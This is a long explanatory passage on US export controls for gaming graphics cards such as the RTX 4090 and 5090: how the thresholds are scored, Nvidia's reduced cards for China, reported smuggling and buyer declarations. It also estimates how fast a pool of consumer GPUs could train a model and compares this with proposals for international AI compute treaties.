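Buyers could get around a limit on single chips by using several smaller ones. Three chips with a TPP of 1,700 each total 5,100, though each is far below the limit of 4,800. BIS therefore added a second measure, performance density, which is the TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. Only parts made with modern, non-planar transistors count towards the area. Dividing a large chip into three equal pieces reduces the TPP of each piece but leaves the performance density unchanged.

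The strictest category, 3A090.a, covers chips with a TPP of at least 4,800, or with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92. A second category, 3A090.b, covers some less dense chips. Computers containing a 3A090.a chip also need a licence, so an exporter cannot avoid the rule by shipping a graphics card inside a finished PC.

### The data-centre marketing test

The density limit would have covered many ordinary gaming cards, so BIS exempted chips that score below 4,800 and whose makers neither designed nor marketed them for data centres. BIS wanted to prevent the limits from covering more and more consumer chips as those chips improved.

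Under this test, Nvidia's L4, a data-centre card, and its RTX 4070, a gaming card, faced different export rules, although they use the same chip design and have nearly the same score. In late 2023, a company needed a licence to send an L4 to China but could send any number of RTX 4070s to an ordinary customer there without one.

| Card | Market | TPP | Density | Export to China under the 2023 rule |
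|---|---|---|---|---|
| L4 | Data centres | 1,940 | 6.6 | Licence |
| RTX 4070 | Gaming | 1,870 | 6.3 | Free |
| RTX 4090 D | Gaming | 4,707 | 7.7 | Free |
| RTX 4090 | Gaming | 5,285 | 8.7 | Licence or notification |
| RTX 5090 D | Gaming | 4,750 | 6.3 | Free |
| RTX 5090 | Gaming | 6,704 | 8.9 | Licence or notification |

The test depends on the maker's intent, and the maker controls most of the evidence. Since 2017, Nvidia's software licence for its gaming cards has barred most use in data centres, which helps the company argue that it does not market them for data centres. A buyer who ignores the software licence does not change the card's classification. Other controls do depend on the buyer, so a card that a shop in Shanghai can import freely may need an export licence if it is going to a Chinese military laboratory.

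#### Notifying BIS

Gaming cards above 4,800 lose the exemption but remain eligible for the Notified Advanced Computing licence exception. Under the 2023 rule, an exporter with a written purchase order from China could notify BIS of the planned shipment. BIS and other agencies then had 25 days to review it. If they raised no objection, the exporter received a confirmation number and could ship the cards. Later shipments under the same order needed no further notice. The exception did not cover military users or uses.

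BIS reviewed ordinary licence applications for China under a "presumption of denial", meaning that it would normally refuse them. The exception gave gaming cards a better chance than data-centre chips in the same category, which could not use it. For many other restricted countries, the exporter did not have to notify BIS.

Many news reports called the RTX 4090 rule a "ban", which overstates it, but the practical difference was small. Nvidia withdrew the card from its Chinese range and designed a slower one that needed neither a licence nor a notification.

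### Cards made to fit the limit

Nvidia announced the RTX 4090 D in December 2023 and said it had designed the card to comply fully with the export rules. The card has the same advertised clock speed as the RTX 4090 but 456 tensor cores instead of 512, which reduces its TPP by 11% to 4,707, or 98% of the limit. It also has 11% fewer of the processors that draw games, so it runs games somewhat more slowly.

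Graphics cards often run faster than advertised, and an RTX 4090 D would exceed the limit with a clock speed only 2% higher. At 2.7 GHz, it would score about 5,040. Its actual speed does not affect its legal status, because the rule uses the highest speed the manufacturer claims in a manual or brochure.

Nvidia was more selective with the RTX 5090 D in 2025, keeping all the processors that draw games and slowing only the AI arithmetic, by 29%. The card's TPP is 4,750, but Chinese players get almost the same gaming performance as buyers elsewhere.

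Later in 2025, Nvidia replaced the RTX 5090 D with the RTX 5090 D V2, which has 24 gigabytes of memory instead of 32 and a quarter less memory bandwidth. These cuts did not affect the card's total processing performance (TPP) score, which does not take memory into account. Earlier that year, the US government had told Nvidia that it needed a licence to export the H20, a data-centre chip made for China, and other chips that matched its memory or link speeds. Nvidia may have released the V2 because it was concerned about further limits of this kind.

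In early December 2023, Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, warned chipmakers that if they redesigned an AI chip around a cut-off line, she would control it the next day. Nvidia launched the RTX 4090 D less than four weeks later, and BIS did not restrict it. Raimondo was probably thinking mainly of data-centre chips.

### Scoring a PlayStation

The standard PlayStation 5 has a TPP of about 330 (10.3 single-precision teraFLOPS multiplied by 32 bits), or 7% of the limit.

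Sony's PlayStation 5 Pro, launched in 2024, comes much closer. Sony added circuits that use AI to sharpen the picture and rated them at 300 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which gives a TPP of 2,400. A chip with that score exceeds the density limit if its area is under about 405 square millimetres, and the console's chip is well below that size. It would therefore fall into the strictest category if Sony sold it for data centres.

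The PlayStation 5 Pro qualifies for the exemption because it is a games machine. Its chip still belongs in a lower category, 3A991, which includes chips that do at least 8 trillion operations a second. Like the PlayStation 3, the console needs a licence on performance grounds only for the few countries subject to anti-terrorism controls. A successor with twice its score would reach 4,800, and Sony would then need either a licence or BIS's consent through the notification procedure to sell it in China.

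### What changed in 2026

In January 2026 BIS relaxed its licence policy for China, replacing a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The change mainly benefited Nvidia's H200, a data-centre chip with a TPP of about 15,800. The RTX 5090 is well within both limits, with a TPP of 6,704 and memory bandwidth of 1,792 gigabytes a second.

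The new policy requires applicants to certify that there is enough supply for American customers and that exports will not take manufacturing capacity away from them, which is awkward for a gaming card. In October 2026, TechSpot's *Buying an RTX 5090 from Micro Center now means signing a form* put the RTX 5090's usual American price at more than $7,000, three and a half times its $1,999 launch price. TechSpot also described the standard RTX 5090 as still restricted for mainland China.

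Since November 2023, exporters have needed a licence to supply controlled chips to any company that is headquartered in China or Macau, or whose ultimate parent is. A Chinese games studio's London office therefore counts as a Chinese customer when it orders an RTX 5090. The Bureau of Industry and Security reminded exporters of this requirement on 31 May 2026 in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*.

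#### Renting chips abroad

A company can also use a chip without importing it, by renting time on a computer in another country. A commenter on the 2022 rule warned of this, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) replied in 2023 that it shared the concern. Its rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (November 2026) requires a licence for controlled chips if the exporter knows that they will go to a data centre that supplies "significant" computing power to Chinese-headquartered companies.

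The threshold is a combined TPP of 12 million, according to a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). It applies to one data centre or to several that operate together as a unit. A data centre could reach it with about 760 of Nvidia's H100 data-centre chips or 1,790 RTX 5090s.

Gaming cards appear to be covered, although BIS wrote the rule with data-centre chips in mind. The control applies to nearly everything in category 3A090 and to computers that contain such chips. Gaming cards are exempt from that category only if they score below 4,800. On this reading, a company that rents 2,000 RTX 5090s to a Chinese customer needs a licence, but one that rents out RTX 5080s, which score about 3,600, does not. The rule's summary exempts systems that recommend products or posts, but it does not mention cloud gaming.

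The same rule requires licences for controlled chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because BIS thinks smugglers are especially likely to use these countries. Exporters do not need a licence to supply customers headquartered in the United States if they report the shipment. The controlled chips again include the RTX 5090, so distributors that supply gamers in Bangkok or São Paulo may need licences unless another exception applies.

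Ferreira (2026) reported in *China threatens "countermeasures" on the face of new AI GPU rental* that China had threatened countermeasures. Morales (2026) reported in *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule* that Nvidia had warned its customers they could now be sued for serving Chinese clients.

### BIS's reasons and its critics

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) bases its case for the export controls on what AI could do for China's armed forces. In its 2023 rule, BIS argued that AI models could improve the design of weapons of mass destruction and speed up military planning. It also listed military uses in unmanned combat systems, automatic target recognition, hypersonic missile guidance, and cyber attacks. BIS wrote that China wanted advanced chips to help it surpass the military capability of the United States and its allies.

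These arguments concern large AI systems, and BIS made no separate case that gaming cards were dangerous. It described the chips eligible for notification as "consumer-grade" and said the procedure would let officials judge the risk they posed. It also asked the public how to exempt more chips that were of no concern for training large systems. The TPP score of 4,800 is therefore a rough boundary drawn for data-centre chips, and the fastest gaming cards happened to cross it. How useful such cards are for training also depends on their memory and links.

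Companies that commented on the 2022 rule had broader objections. One wrote that the rule was too complicated for anyone but a small group of specialists to understand, and that others would refuse legal sales to be safe. A member of Congress passed on a constituent's fear that foreign products, including Chinese ones, would replace American ones. BIS said it was simplifying the rule and shared the concern about controls that disadvantage only American companies.

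Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, made the second argument more strongly in 2025, when he called the export controls a failure that had encouraged Chinese companies to develop their own chips. Nvidia has a commercial interest in that view. In January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, a rule that would have extended chip licensing worldwide. Nvidia attacked the rule, complaining that it would control technology already common in gaming PCs. BIS never enforced it and formally withdrew it in November 2026.

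A fixed limit also covers more of the market as cards improve. The RTX 4080, Nvidia's second-best gaming card in 2022, scored about 3,120, and its 2025 successor, the RTX 5080, scored 3,600. If the score keeps rising by 15% with each generation, the second-best card will be just under the 4,800 limit after two more generations and well over it after three. US limits on computer exports had the same problem in the 1990s, and the government raised them repeatedly.

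### Cards that reached China anyway

Chinese workshops began rebuilding RTX 4090s for AI servers in late 2023. The standard card takes up three or more slots and its fans blow hot air around inside the case, which is acceptable in a gaming PC but not in a server with eight cards side by side. The workshops moved the chip and memory to a slimmer board and fitted a cooler that blew the air out of the back. Some later doubled the memory from 24 to 48 gigabytes.

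The conversions show that buyers wanted the RTX 4090 for work it was not designed to do, and that a small workshop could remove some of the differences between a gaming card and a server card. They are weaker evidence of smuggling, because Chinese shops had sold the RTX 4090 legally for a year and many of the converted cards may have come from that stock.

The RTX 5090 never had a legal period like that in China because the limit was already in force when Nvidia launched it. A photograph posted on Reddit seemed to show hundreds of them on pallets in a Chinese city. TweakTown's *MSI denies involvement after a shipment of its GeForce RTX 5090 GPUs* reported that the boxes were branded MSI, a Taiwanese manufacturer, and that the models were clearly visible. Overclock3D's *MSI denies involvement in HUGE Chinese RTX 5090 imports* reported MSI's reply that it shipped only the RTX 5090 D and the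 D V2 to China, and that any others must have come through unauthorised distributors.

Nobody has verified where the photograph was taken. In *MSI Denies Involvement In Smuggling Pallets Of GeForce RTX 5090 GPUs*, HotHardware saw little reason to doubt MSI's denial, because the card sold well without Chinese customers. At the time, the cheapest one in stock at Best Buy cost about $2,400. If the photograph is genuine, someone obtained the cards by the pallet, probably from a wholesaler rather than from shops.

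American prosecutors have concentrated on data-centre chips, but at least one case included gaming cards. In August 2025, federal prosecutors in California charged two Chinese nationals with sending tens of millions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips to China without licences, partly through Singapore and Malaysia. The chips allegedly included RTX 4090s as well as H100s. The largest cases do not appear to involve gaming cards. *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* (Shilov, 2026) reported that in November 2026 the Commerce Department put the company Megaspeed and six affiliates on its Entity List over concerns that AI accelerators were reaching China.

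This evidence shows that some restricted gaming cards have reached China despite the control, but not how many. Neither BIS nor Nvidia has published an estimate.

### A declaration at the shop counter

At the end of September 2026, Micro Center, an American chain of computer shops, began asking people who bought an RTX 5090 to identify themselves and promise not to export it. A Reddit user called Krothic reported the procedure after buying a prebuilt PC that contained the card. The shop manager told him it was two days old, according to TechSpot.

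To buy an RTX 5090, Krothic had to fill in a form and let the shop scan his driving licence. *离大谱！买RTX 5090要签保证书* (2026), from the Chinese technology news site 快科技, reports that the sale took place in Tustin, California, and that the form asks for the buyer's full legal name, address, photo identification, telephone number and email address. If someone else will use the card, the buyer must name that person and state where the card will be installed and what it is for. The form also includes the words "no export, no exceptions".

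That is stricter than the law, which lets Americans take an RTX 5090 to Canada or Germany without a licence. According to 快科技's headline, the form prohibits resale, but the wording TechSpot describes seems to rule out only a sale that would cause the computer to leave the country. Some Reddit users said Micro Center had refused to sell them an RTX 5090 because they had bought one before. Japan's 2000 rule had a similar effect on travellers with a PlayStation 2, but customs officers enforced it at the border.

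#### Who asked for it?

Micro Center's form for RTX 5090 buyers follows federal advice, but the government does not appear to require it, according to TweakTown's *Micro Center starts asking RTX 5090 buyers for ID* (2026). The advice most likely comes from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), whose *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) warns companies about illegal schemes to divert advanced chips and products containing them. In its 2023 rule, BIS also called end-user statements "a good compliance practice", though it was discussing supercomputers and did not expect a statement from every computer user.

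An ordinary sale inside the United States needs no export licence, but a seller who knows that the customer plans an illegal export may also break the law. Asking customers to sign a promise not to export the GPU illegally helps a shop show that it did not know of such a plan.

Other sellers have similar forms. The hardware reseller xByte (2026) asks customers to certify that they will not use its products for military purposes, and it restricts resale. MSI's *MAG A1200PLS PCIE5*, a page in the company's American online shop, asks buyers of a power supply to declare that they will put it to civilian use.

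#### What the form can do

A declaration may deter a student from buying one card to sell to an exporter. It also gives investigators a name if someone sends many buyers to the same shops. But according to 快科技, the form does not record the card's serial number, so an official who found an RTX 5090 in Shenzhen could not trace it to the person who signed for it using the form alone.

The shop also cannot control what happens after the first sale. A buyer may intend to keep the computer, then sell it two years later to someone who exports it. A smuggler can recruit people with clean records to buy one card each, though this is slow and requires a lot of trust when each card costs more than $7,000. Someone who can get cards by the pallet from a distributor never sees the form.

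## Console clusters and pooled gaming GPUs compared

The US Air Force could build Condor cheaply because Sony made millions of PlayStation 3s for gamers. A buyer today might pool gaming graphics cards for the same reason. Like the console, Nvidia's RTX 5090 is sold in shops, is fastest at low-precision arithmetic, and has links to other units that are slow compared with its processor. But it has far more memory, it runs standard software, and Nvidia makes a profit on every card.

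### A PlayStation 3 beside an RTX 5090

Most of the card's figures below come from Nvidia's description of its design. The console's price is what the Air Force paid in 2010.

| | PlayStation 3 | RTX 5090 |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | 256 megabytes | 32 gigabytes |
| Memory bandwidth | 25.6 GB/s | 1,792 GB/s |
| Single-precision peak | 153.6 GFLOPS | 104,800 GFLOPS |
| Double-precision peak | 11 GFLOPS | 1,640 GFLOPS |
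| Connection | Ethernet port, 0.125 GB/s each way | PC slot, 64 GB/s each way |
| Power in use | 111 watts | up to 575 watts |
| Price | $390 | $1,999 at launch, over $7,000 in October 2026 |

Three RTX 5090s have a higher single-precision peak than all of Condor's consoles together. The console is 14 times slower in double precision than in single precision, and the card is 64 times slower. Nvidia includes a few double-precision circuits in the card only so that programs that need them will run correctly. A pool of 1,760 cards would have a double-precision peak of about 2.9 petaFLOPS, roughly a thousandth of the peak of LineShine, the fastest supercomputer on the November 2026 list.

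Developers train AI models mostly with 16-bit numbers, adding the products in 32 bits to limit rounding errors. The RTX 5090 does this at 209.5 teraFLOPS, twice its ordinary single-precision speed. The card's arithmetic is well suited to AI training, which worries governments now, while the PlayStation 3's was badly suited to the nuclear simulations that worried them in its day.

Memory was the consoles' worst limitation, and an RTX 5090 has 128 times as much as a PlayStation 3. Two of the cards could hold the airflow model with a billion grid points, which needed at least 200 consoles. Memory bandwidth has grown less than arithmetic speed, however. To keep the console's vector cores busy, a program had to use each number it fetched in 24 operations. On the card, it has to use each number in about 234. Large matrix multiplications, which make up most of AI training, reach that easily. A simulation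 that uses each number only a few times would leave most of the card's arithmetic capacity idle.

The RTX 5090 is also much easier to program than the Cell. It uses CUDA, Nvidia's programming system, as do the company's data-centre chips. Standard AI packages such as PyTorch already support CUDA, so a developer can often move a program between the two kinds of chip with few changes. Unlike consoles, the cards need servers. At eight cards per server, 1,760 cards would need 220 servers.

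Unlike Sony, Nvidia has no reason to subsidise clusters, and its card prices rise when buyers compete. The FPS Review's *NVIDIA Delivers 57-Page Whitepaper on RTX "Blackwell" GPUs* gave a launch price of $1,999, or about $10 per teraFLOPS of 16-bit arithmetic. At $7,000, the card costs $33 per teraFLOPS. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) puts the price of 16 of Nvidia's H100 data-centre chips at about $500,000, or $32 per teraFLOPS. Unless H100s have also become more expensive, the gaming card has lost its price advantage, whereas the console had a roughly tenfold advantage over Cell servers.

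### Training a model on 1,760 cards

Suppose a buyer pooled 1,760 RTX 5090s, the number of consoles in the Air Force's announcement of Condor. Their combined 16-bit peak would be

1,760 × 209.5 teraFLOPS = 368,720 teraFLOPS.

Real training programs fall well short of the peak. At 30% use, the pool would do about 1.1 × 10¹⁷ operations a second. A training run of 10²⁴ operations would then take

10²⁴ / (1.1 × 10¹⁷) ≈ 9 million seconds, or about 105 days.

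A run of 10²⁶ operations would take a hundred times as long, nearly 29 years.

*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) lists how many operations it took to train some well-known models. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, took 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, which would occupy the pool for about 11 months. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in 2025, took an estimated 6.6 × 10²⁵, which would take the pool 19 years. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, applies to a developer once a training run reaches 10²⁶ operations.

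An H100 has a 16-bit peak of 989 teraFLOPS, so the pool equals about 373 H100s. Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the largest AI data centres had the computing power of more than 100,000 H100s. The pool would have less than 0.4% of that. At the same 30% use, a data centre of 100,000 H100s would finish the 10²⁶ run in 39 days. Companies have since built larger data centres, so the gap is wider in late 2026.

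Total processing performance (TPP), the score used in US export rules, makes the pool look twice as powerful. An RTX 5090 scores 6,704 and an H100 scores 15,824, so by TPP, 1,760 RTX 5090s equal 746 H100s. The pool looks more powerful because TPP uses a chip's best result. The RTX 5090 runs twice as fast when it adds up products in 16 bits instead of 32, but that loses accuracy, and developers usually avoid it in training. The H100 is equally fast either way.

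The cards alone would cost $12.3 million at $7,000 each and draw about a megawatt, four times as much as all of Condor. An equivalent set of 373 H100s would draw about 260 kilowatts. Over a 105-day run, the H100s would use nearly 1,900 megawatt-hours less, not counting cooling.

### Why slow links matter more for training than for radar

The 105-day estimate assumes that the network rarely slows the cards down. That was true of Condor's radar program, because each console processed its own part of the picture and never used another console's results.

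Training one large model is different because all the cards work on the same set of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Each group of cards processes different examples and calculates how the parameters should change. The groups then average their changes before starting the next step, so a late group delays all the others.

Training a model with 70 billion parameters typically requires about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, to hold the parameter, its latest change and some running averages. That adds up to 1,120 gigabytes, so one copy of the model must be spread over at least 35 cards. If each copy has 44 cards to leave room for other data, the pool holds 40 copies.

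Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, the word fragment that language models process. If each step covers 4 million tokens, it needs 1.7 × 10¹⁸ operations and lasts about 15 seconds. Each card must also send about 6.2 gigabytes per step to average the changes in 16-bit form. This would take 83 seconds at 600 million bits a second, the network speed that researchers in Tennessee measured on the PlayStation 3. Even if the cards could calculate and send at the same time, the 10²⁴ run would take about 19 months instead of 105 days. The estimate leaves out the time that the 44 cards in each copy would need to pass intermediate results to one another.

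Training does more arithmetic for each number it sends than the radar program did, about 300,000 operations compared with 90,000. But the card is so much faster than the console that it needs far more operations per number to stay busy. On the same network, about 8,000 were enough for a PlayStation 3, while an RTX 5090 running at 30% of its peak needs 1.7 million.

A PC or server can take a faster network adapter, whereas a console's Ethernet port could not be upgraded. At 10 billion bits a second, sending the changes would take five seconds, less time than the arithmetic. According to Rahman, modern data centres commonly use connections of 400 billion bits a second or more. At that speed, sending the changes would take about an eighth of a second.

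The card's slot also limits how fast it can exchange data with other chips. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, compared the H100, which exchanges 900 gigabytes a second with other chips, with the RTX 4090, which exchanges 64, counting both directions in each case. The RTX 5090's newer slot doubles the speed to 128, still a seventh of the H100's. The slower speed matters most when several chips divide each layer of a model and must combine their results many times per step.

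Newer training methods need far less communication because each group trains its own copy of the model for many steps before averaging it with the others, and compresses what it sends. But the largest published run of this kind that Rahman found used 4.8 × 10²³ operations, about half of the 10²⁴ example.

### What Nvidia has tried to restrict

Sony could remove Linux from the PlayStation 3 because it controlled which programs the console could run. Nvidia has less control over its gaming cards because it sells them as hardware that owners can program. It has used a licence to discourage companies from putting the cards in data centres, and once used software to slow cryptocurrency mining.

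#### The data-centre clause

Around the end of 2017, Nvidia changed the licence for its GeForce driver, the software a computer needs to use the company's gaming cards. The new clause barred customers from using the driver in data centres. The Register (2018) noted one exception, for blockchain processing, so a company could run a data centre of gaming cards to mine cryptocurrency but not to train AI models.

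Nvidia explained that it had not built the cards for data centres. Many people thought it wanted customers to buy its similar but more expensive Tesla cards, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Nvidia updates GeForce EULA to prohibit data center use*. The exception for blockchain supports the critics, because mining also keeps cards running day and night, but miners were unlikely to buy Teslas. The corresponding clause in Nvidia's 2025 driver licence has no such exception, and the licence also forbids commercial hosting with the software.

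A customer who breaks the terms of Nvidia's GeForce software licence automatically loses the licence and must destroy every copy of the software. Enforcement seems to have been inconsistent. In *GeForce Software Licence*, a thread on Nvidia's developer forum, the founder of a cloud-computing company asked how other firms could openly rent out GeForce cards. The reply confirmed that data-centre use broke the licence, but did not explain why those firms were still in business.

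The clause probably affects large companies with lawyers most. Shavit lists it as one reason organisations that train large models choose data-centre chips. A foreign weapons laboratory would risk little by breaching the contract, and it could keep using a driver it had already downloaded.

#### The mining limit

In early 2021 cryptocurrency miners were buying so many graphics cards that gamers struggled to find any. Nvidia released the RTX 3060 with a limiter that detected the calculations used to mine the cryptocurrency Ethereum and cut their speed by about half. The company claimed that several layers of security would make the limiter unhackable, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Cops to Uncapping Crypto Performance on RTX 3060*.

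Within weeks of the launch, Nvidia accidentally disabled the limiter by publishing a test driver for developers that let the card mine at full speed. AnandTech's *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle* quotes the company's admission that the driver "inadvertently included code used for internal development". Nvidia withdrew the driver, but miners already had copies.

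Nvidia put an improved mining limiter on the rest of its RTX 30 cards, apart from the RTX 3090. TechPowerUp's *NiceHash Announces That They Have Fully Unlocked NVIDIA Lite Hash Rate Cards* reports that NiceHash, which makes mining software, had found a way to restore 70% of the mining speed by August 2021 and later restored all of it on most models. Club386's *Miners rejoice, gamers despair as NiceHash announces 100% LHR unlock* dates the full unlock to almost a year after Nvidia introduced the limited cards. Digital Trends reported that Nvidia itself seems to have removed the limit in the later driver that added RTX 4090 support.

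The limiter may have reduced miners' profits for some months, but it did not end the shortage. TechPowerUp attributes the shortage's end to the crash in cryptocurrency prices and Ethereum's 2022 move to a system that needs no mining.

A similar limit on AI training would be harder to design. Ethereum mining was a single, fixed calculation that a driver could detect. Training consists mostly of matrix multiplications, which the card also performs when it uses AI to sharpen the picture in a game. Nvidia can slow down all such arithmetic without having to recognise training, as it did in the RTX 5090 D for China, but this slows AI programs for everyone who uses the card.

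### Gaming cards in proposed AI agreements

Some researchers want governments to agree on limits for training the most powerful AI models and to verify each other's compliance. No such agreement exists. Most proposals focus on data-centre chips and do not cover gaming cards.

Shavit, then at Harvard, published an early and detailed plan in 2023. Software built into each data-centre chip would occasionally record a fingerprint of the model the chip was training. Inspectors would examine a random sample of chips and compare the fingerprints with the developer's records, and governments would track chip sales so that nobody could secretly stockpile them.

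Shavit excluded consumer devices partly because their slow links made large training runs inefficient, and partly for ethical reasons. Enforcing rules on small-scale AI work would mean policing people's use of their own computers, which Shavit called "highly unacceptable". The drawback of the plan is that inspectors could not reliably detect training runs small enough for unmonitored chips.

Shavit suggested that if large runs on consumer chips became practical, governments could look for data centres instead of chips, regulate the high-capacity switches that connect them, or add monitoring to consumer hardware. Regulating these switches is more realistic than the controls on ordinary network equipment that American specialists dismissed in 2000, because it would affect only high-end products.

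Shavit also cited Nvidia's mining limit as a precedent for enforcing rules through a chip's built-in software, although by 2023 that precedent was discouraging. Besides these software controls, Shavit wanted inspectors to check the chips for physical tampering.

#### A limit on clusters of any kind

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that believes superhuman AI could cause human extinction. Their draft treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval for those above 10²². Any cluster with more computing power or memory than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared facility open to inspectors.

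The draft has no exemption for gaming hardware. Its definition of AI chips can include products designed for other purposes, and its limits apply to a cluster's total capacity. About 40 RTX 5090s would exceed the memory limit of 1,280 gigabytes, and also the speed limit if inspectors measured speed by TPP. The pool of 1,760 would exceed both limits by a factor of more than 40, and its 105-day run would reach the banned size.

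Ordinary owners would hardly notice the limits. A single RTX 5090 at 30% utilization would need five years to reach 10²² operations. Scher and colleagues remark that nobody would cross the line by accident with "a few old gaming consoles". That is certainly true of the PlayStation 3. It would take more than 5,000 of them to exceed the memory limit, so even Condor's consoles would have been exempt.

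The harder problem is that the limit would not stay safe for long. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of AI capability to a third each year. The treaty would have to lower its cluster limit at the same rate, from 16 H100s to a single RTX 5090 in about four years. They doubt that governments could monitor home computers and consider such monitoring morally undesirable in any case. They would instead ban some AI research to slow the improvement in algorithms, which would restrict researchers' freedom but protect gamers' privacy.

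#### For and against an exemption

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, make the fullest case for exempting consumer GPUs. They propose fitting data-centre chips with a secure processor that could prove how the chip was used or block forbidden uses. They argue that consumer GPUs could probably do without one, provided governments make reasonable efforts to prevent stockpiling and keep the cards out of large clusters. Intelligence agencies and inspectors would probably notice if a state or a large company used them on a large scale. Restrictions on new cards would also do little about the many that are already privately owned.

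The argument is strong if the aim is to control the largest models. Matching 100,000 H100s would take about 472,000 RTX 5090s, which would cost $3.3 billion and draw 270 megawatts. A buyer would struggle to hide a cluster of that size from Nvidia, let alone from an intelligence agency.

The case for exempting gaming cards is weaker under a treaty with a limit as low as 10²⁴. The pool of 1,760 cards could reach that limit in a few months with less than 0.4% of the hardware, and a purchase of that size is not unusual for a wholesaler. Exempting gaming cards as products would leave a gap in such a treaty. A limit on cluster size, like the one Scher and colleagues propose, would close the gap in the treaty's text, if not necessarily in practice, without affecting people who own one or two cards.

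Other researchers are cautious about how long an exemption would remain safe. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) concludes that governments could exclude most GPUs not intended for data centres, but warns that progress in distributed training may make small clusters useful in combination. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) raises the possibility that large training runs could become physically undetectable within a decade. Aarne and Petrie, however, think the extreme case, training very powerful models across large numbers of home computers, is unlikely ever to be feasible.

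Better data would help settle the matter. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) called for a precise estimate of how much computing power someone could pool from consumer GPUs. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) still excluded consumer GPUs from its analysis and left for further research whether they could be used to break an agreement.

An exemption also leaves people free to run models that others have trained, which requires much less communication between chips than training does. A model with 50 billion parameters takes up 25 gigabytes at four bits per parameter, so it fits on one RTX 5090. Shavit accepts that consumer GPUs can run and adapt existing models, and so do Aarne and Petrie, who propose stopping the most powerful models from leaking. That does not help with models that developers publish for anyone to download.

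Aarne and Petrie mention a possible compromise in which governments could encourage manufacturers to sell most consumer AI chips in a form that, like a current console, makes it difficult to run arbitrary software. They suggest doing this through a small tax on general-purpose chips or on fast networking. Sony's removal of Linux similarly limited what PlayStation 3 owners could run, but few of them lost anything they used, whereas many people buy an RTX 5090 partly for design work, video editing or AI. Aarne and Petrie doubt that the benefits of restricting consumer GPUs would justify the burden on trade and ordinary users.
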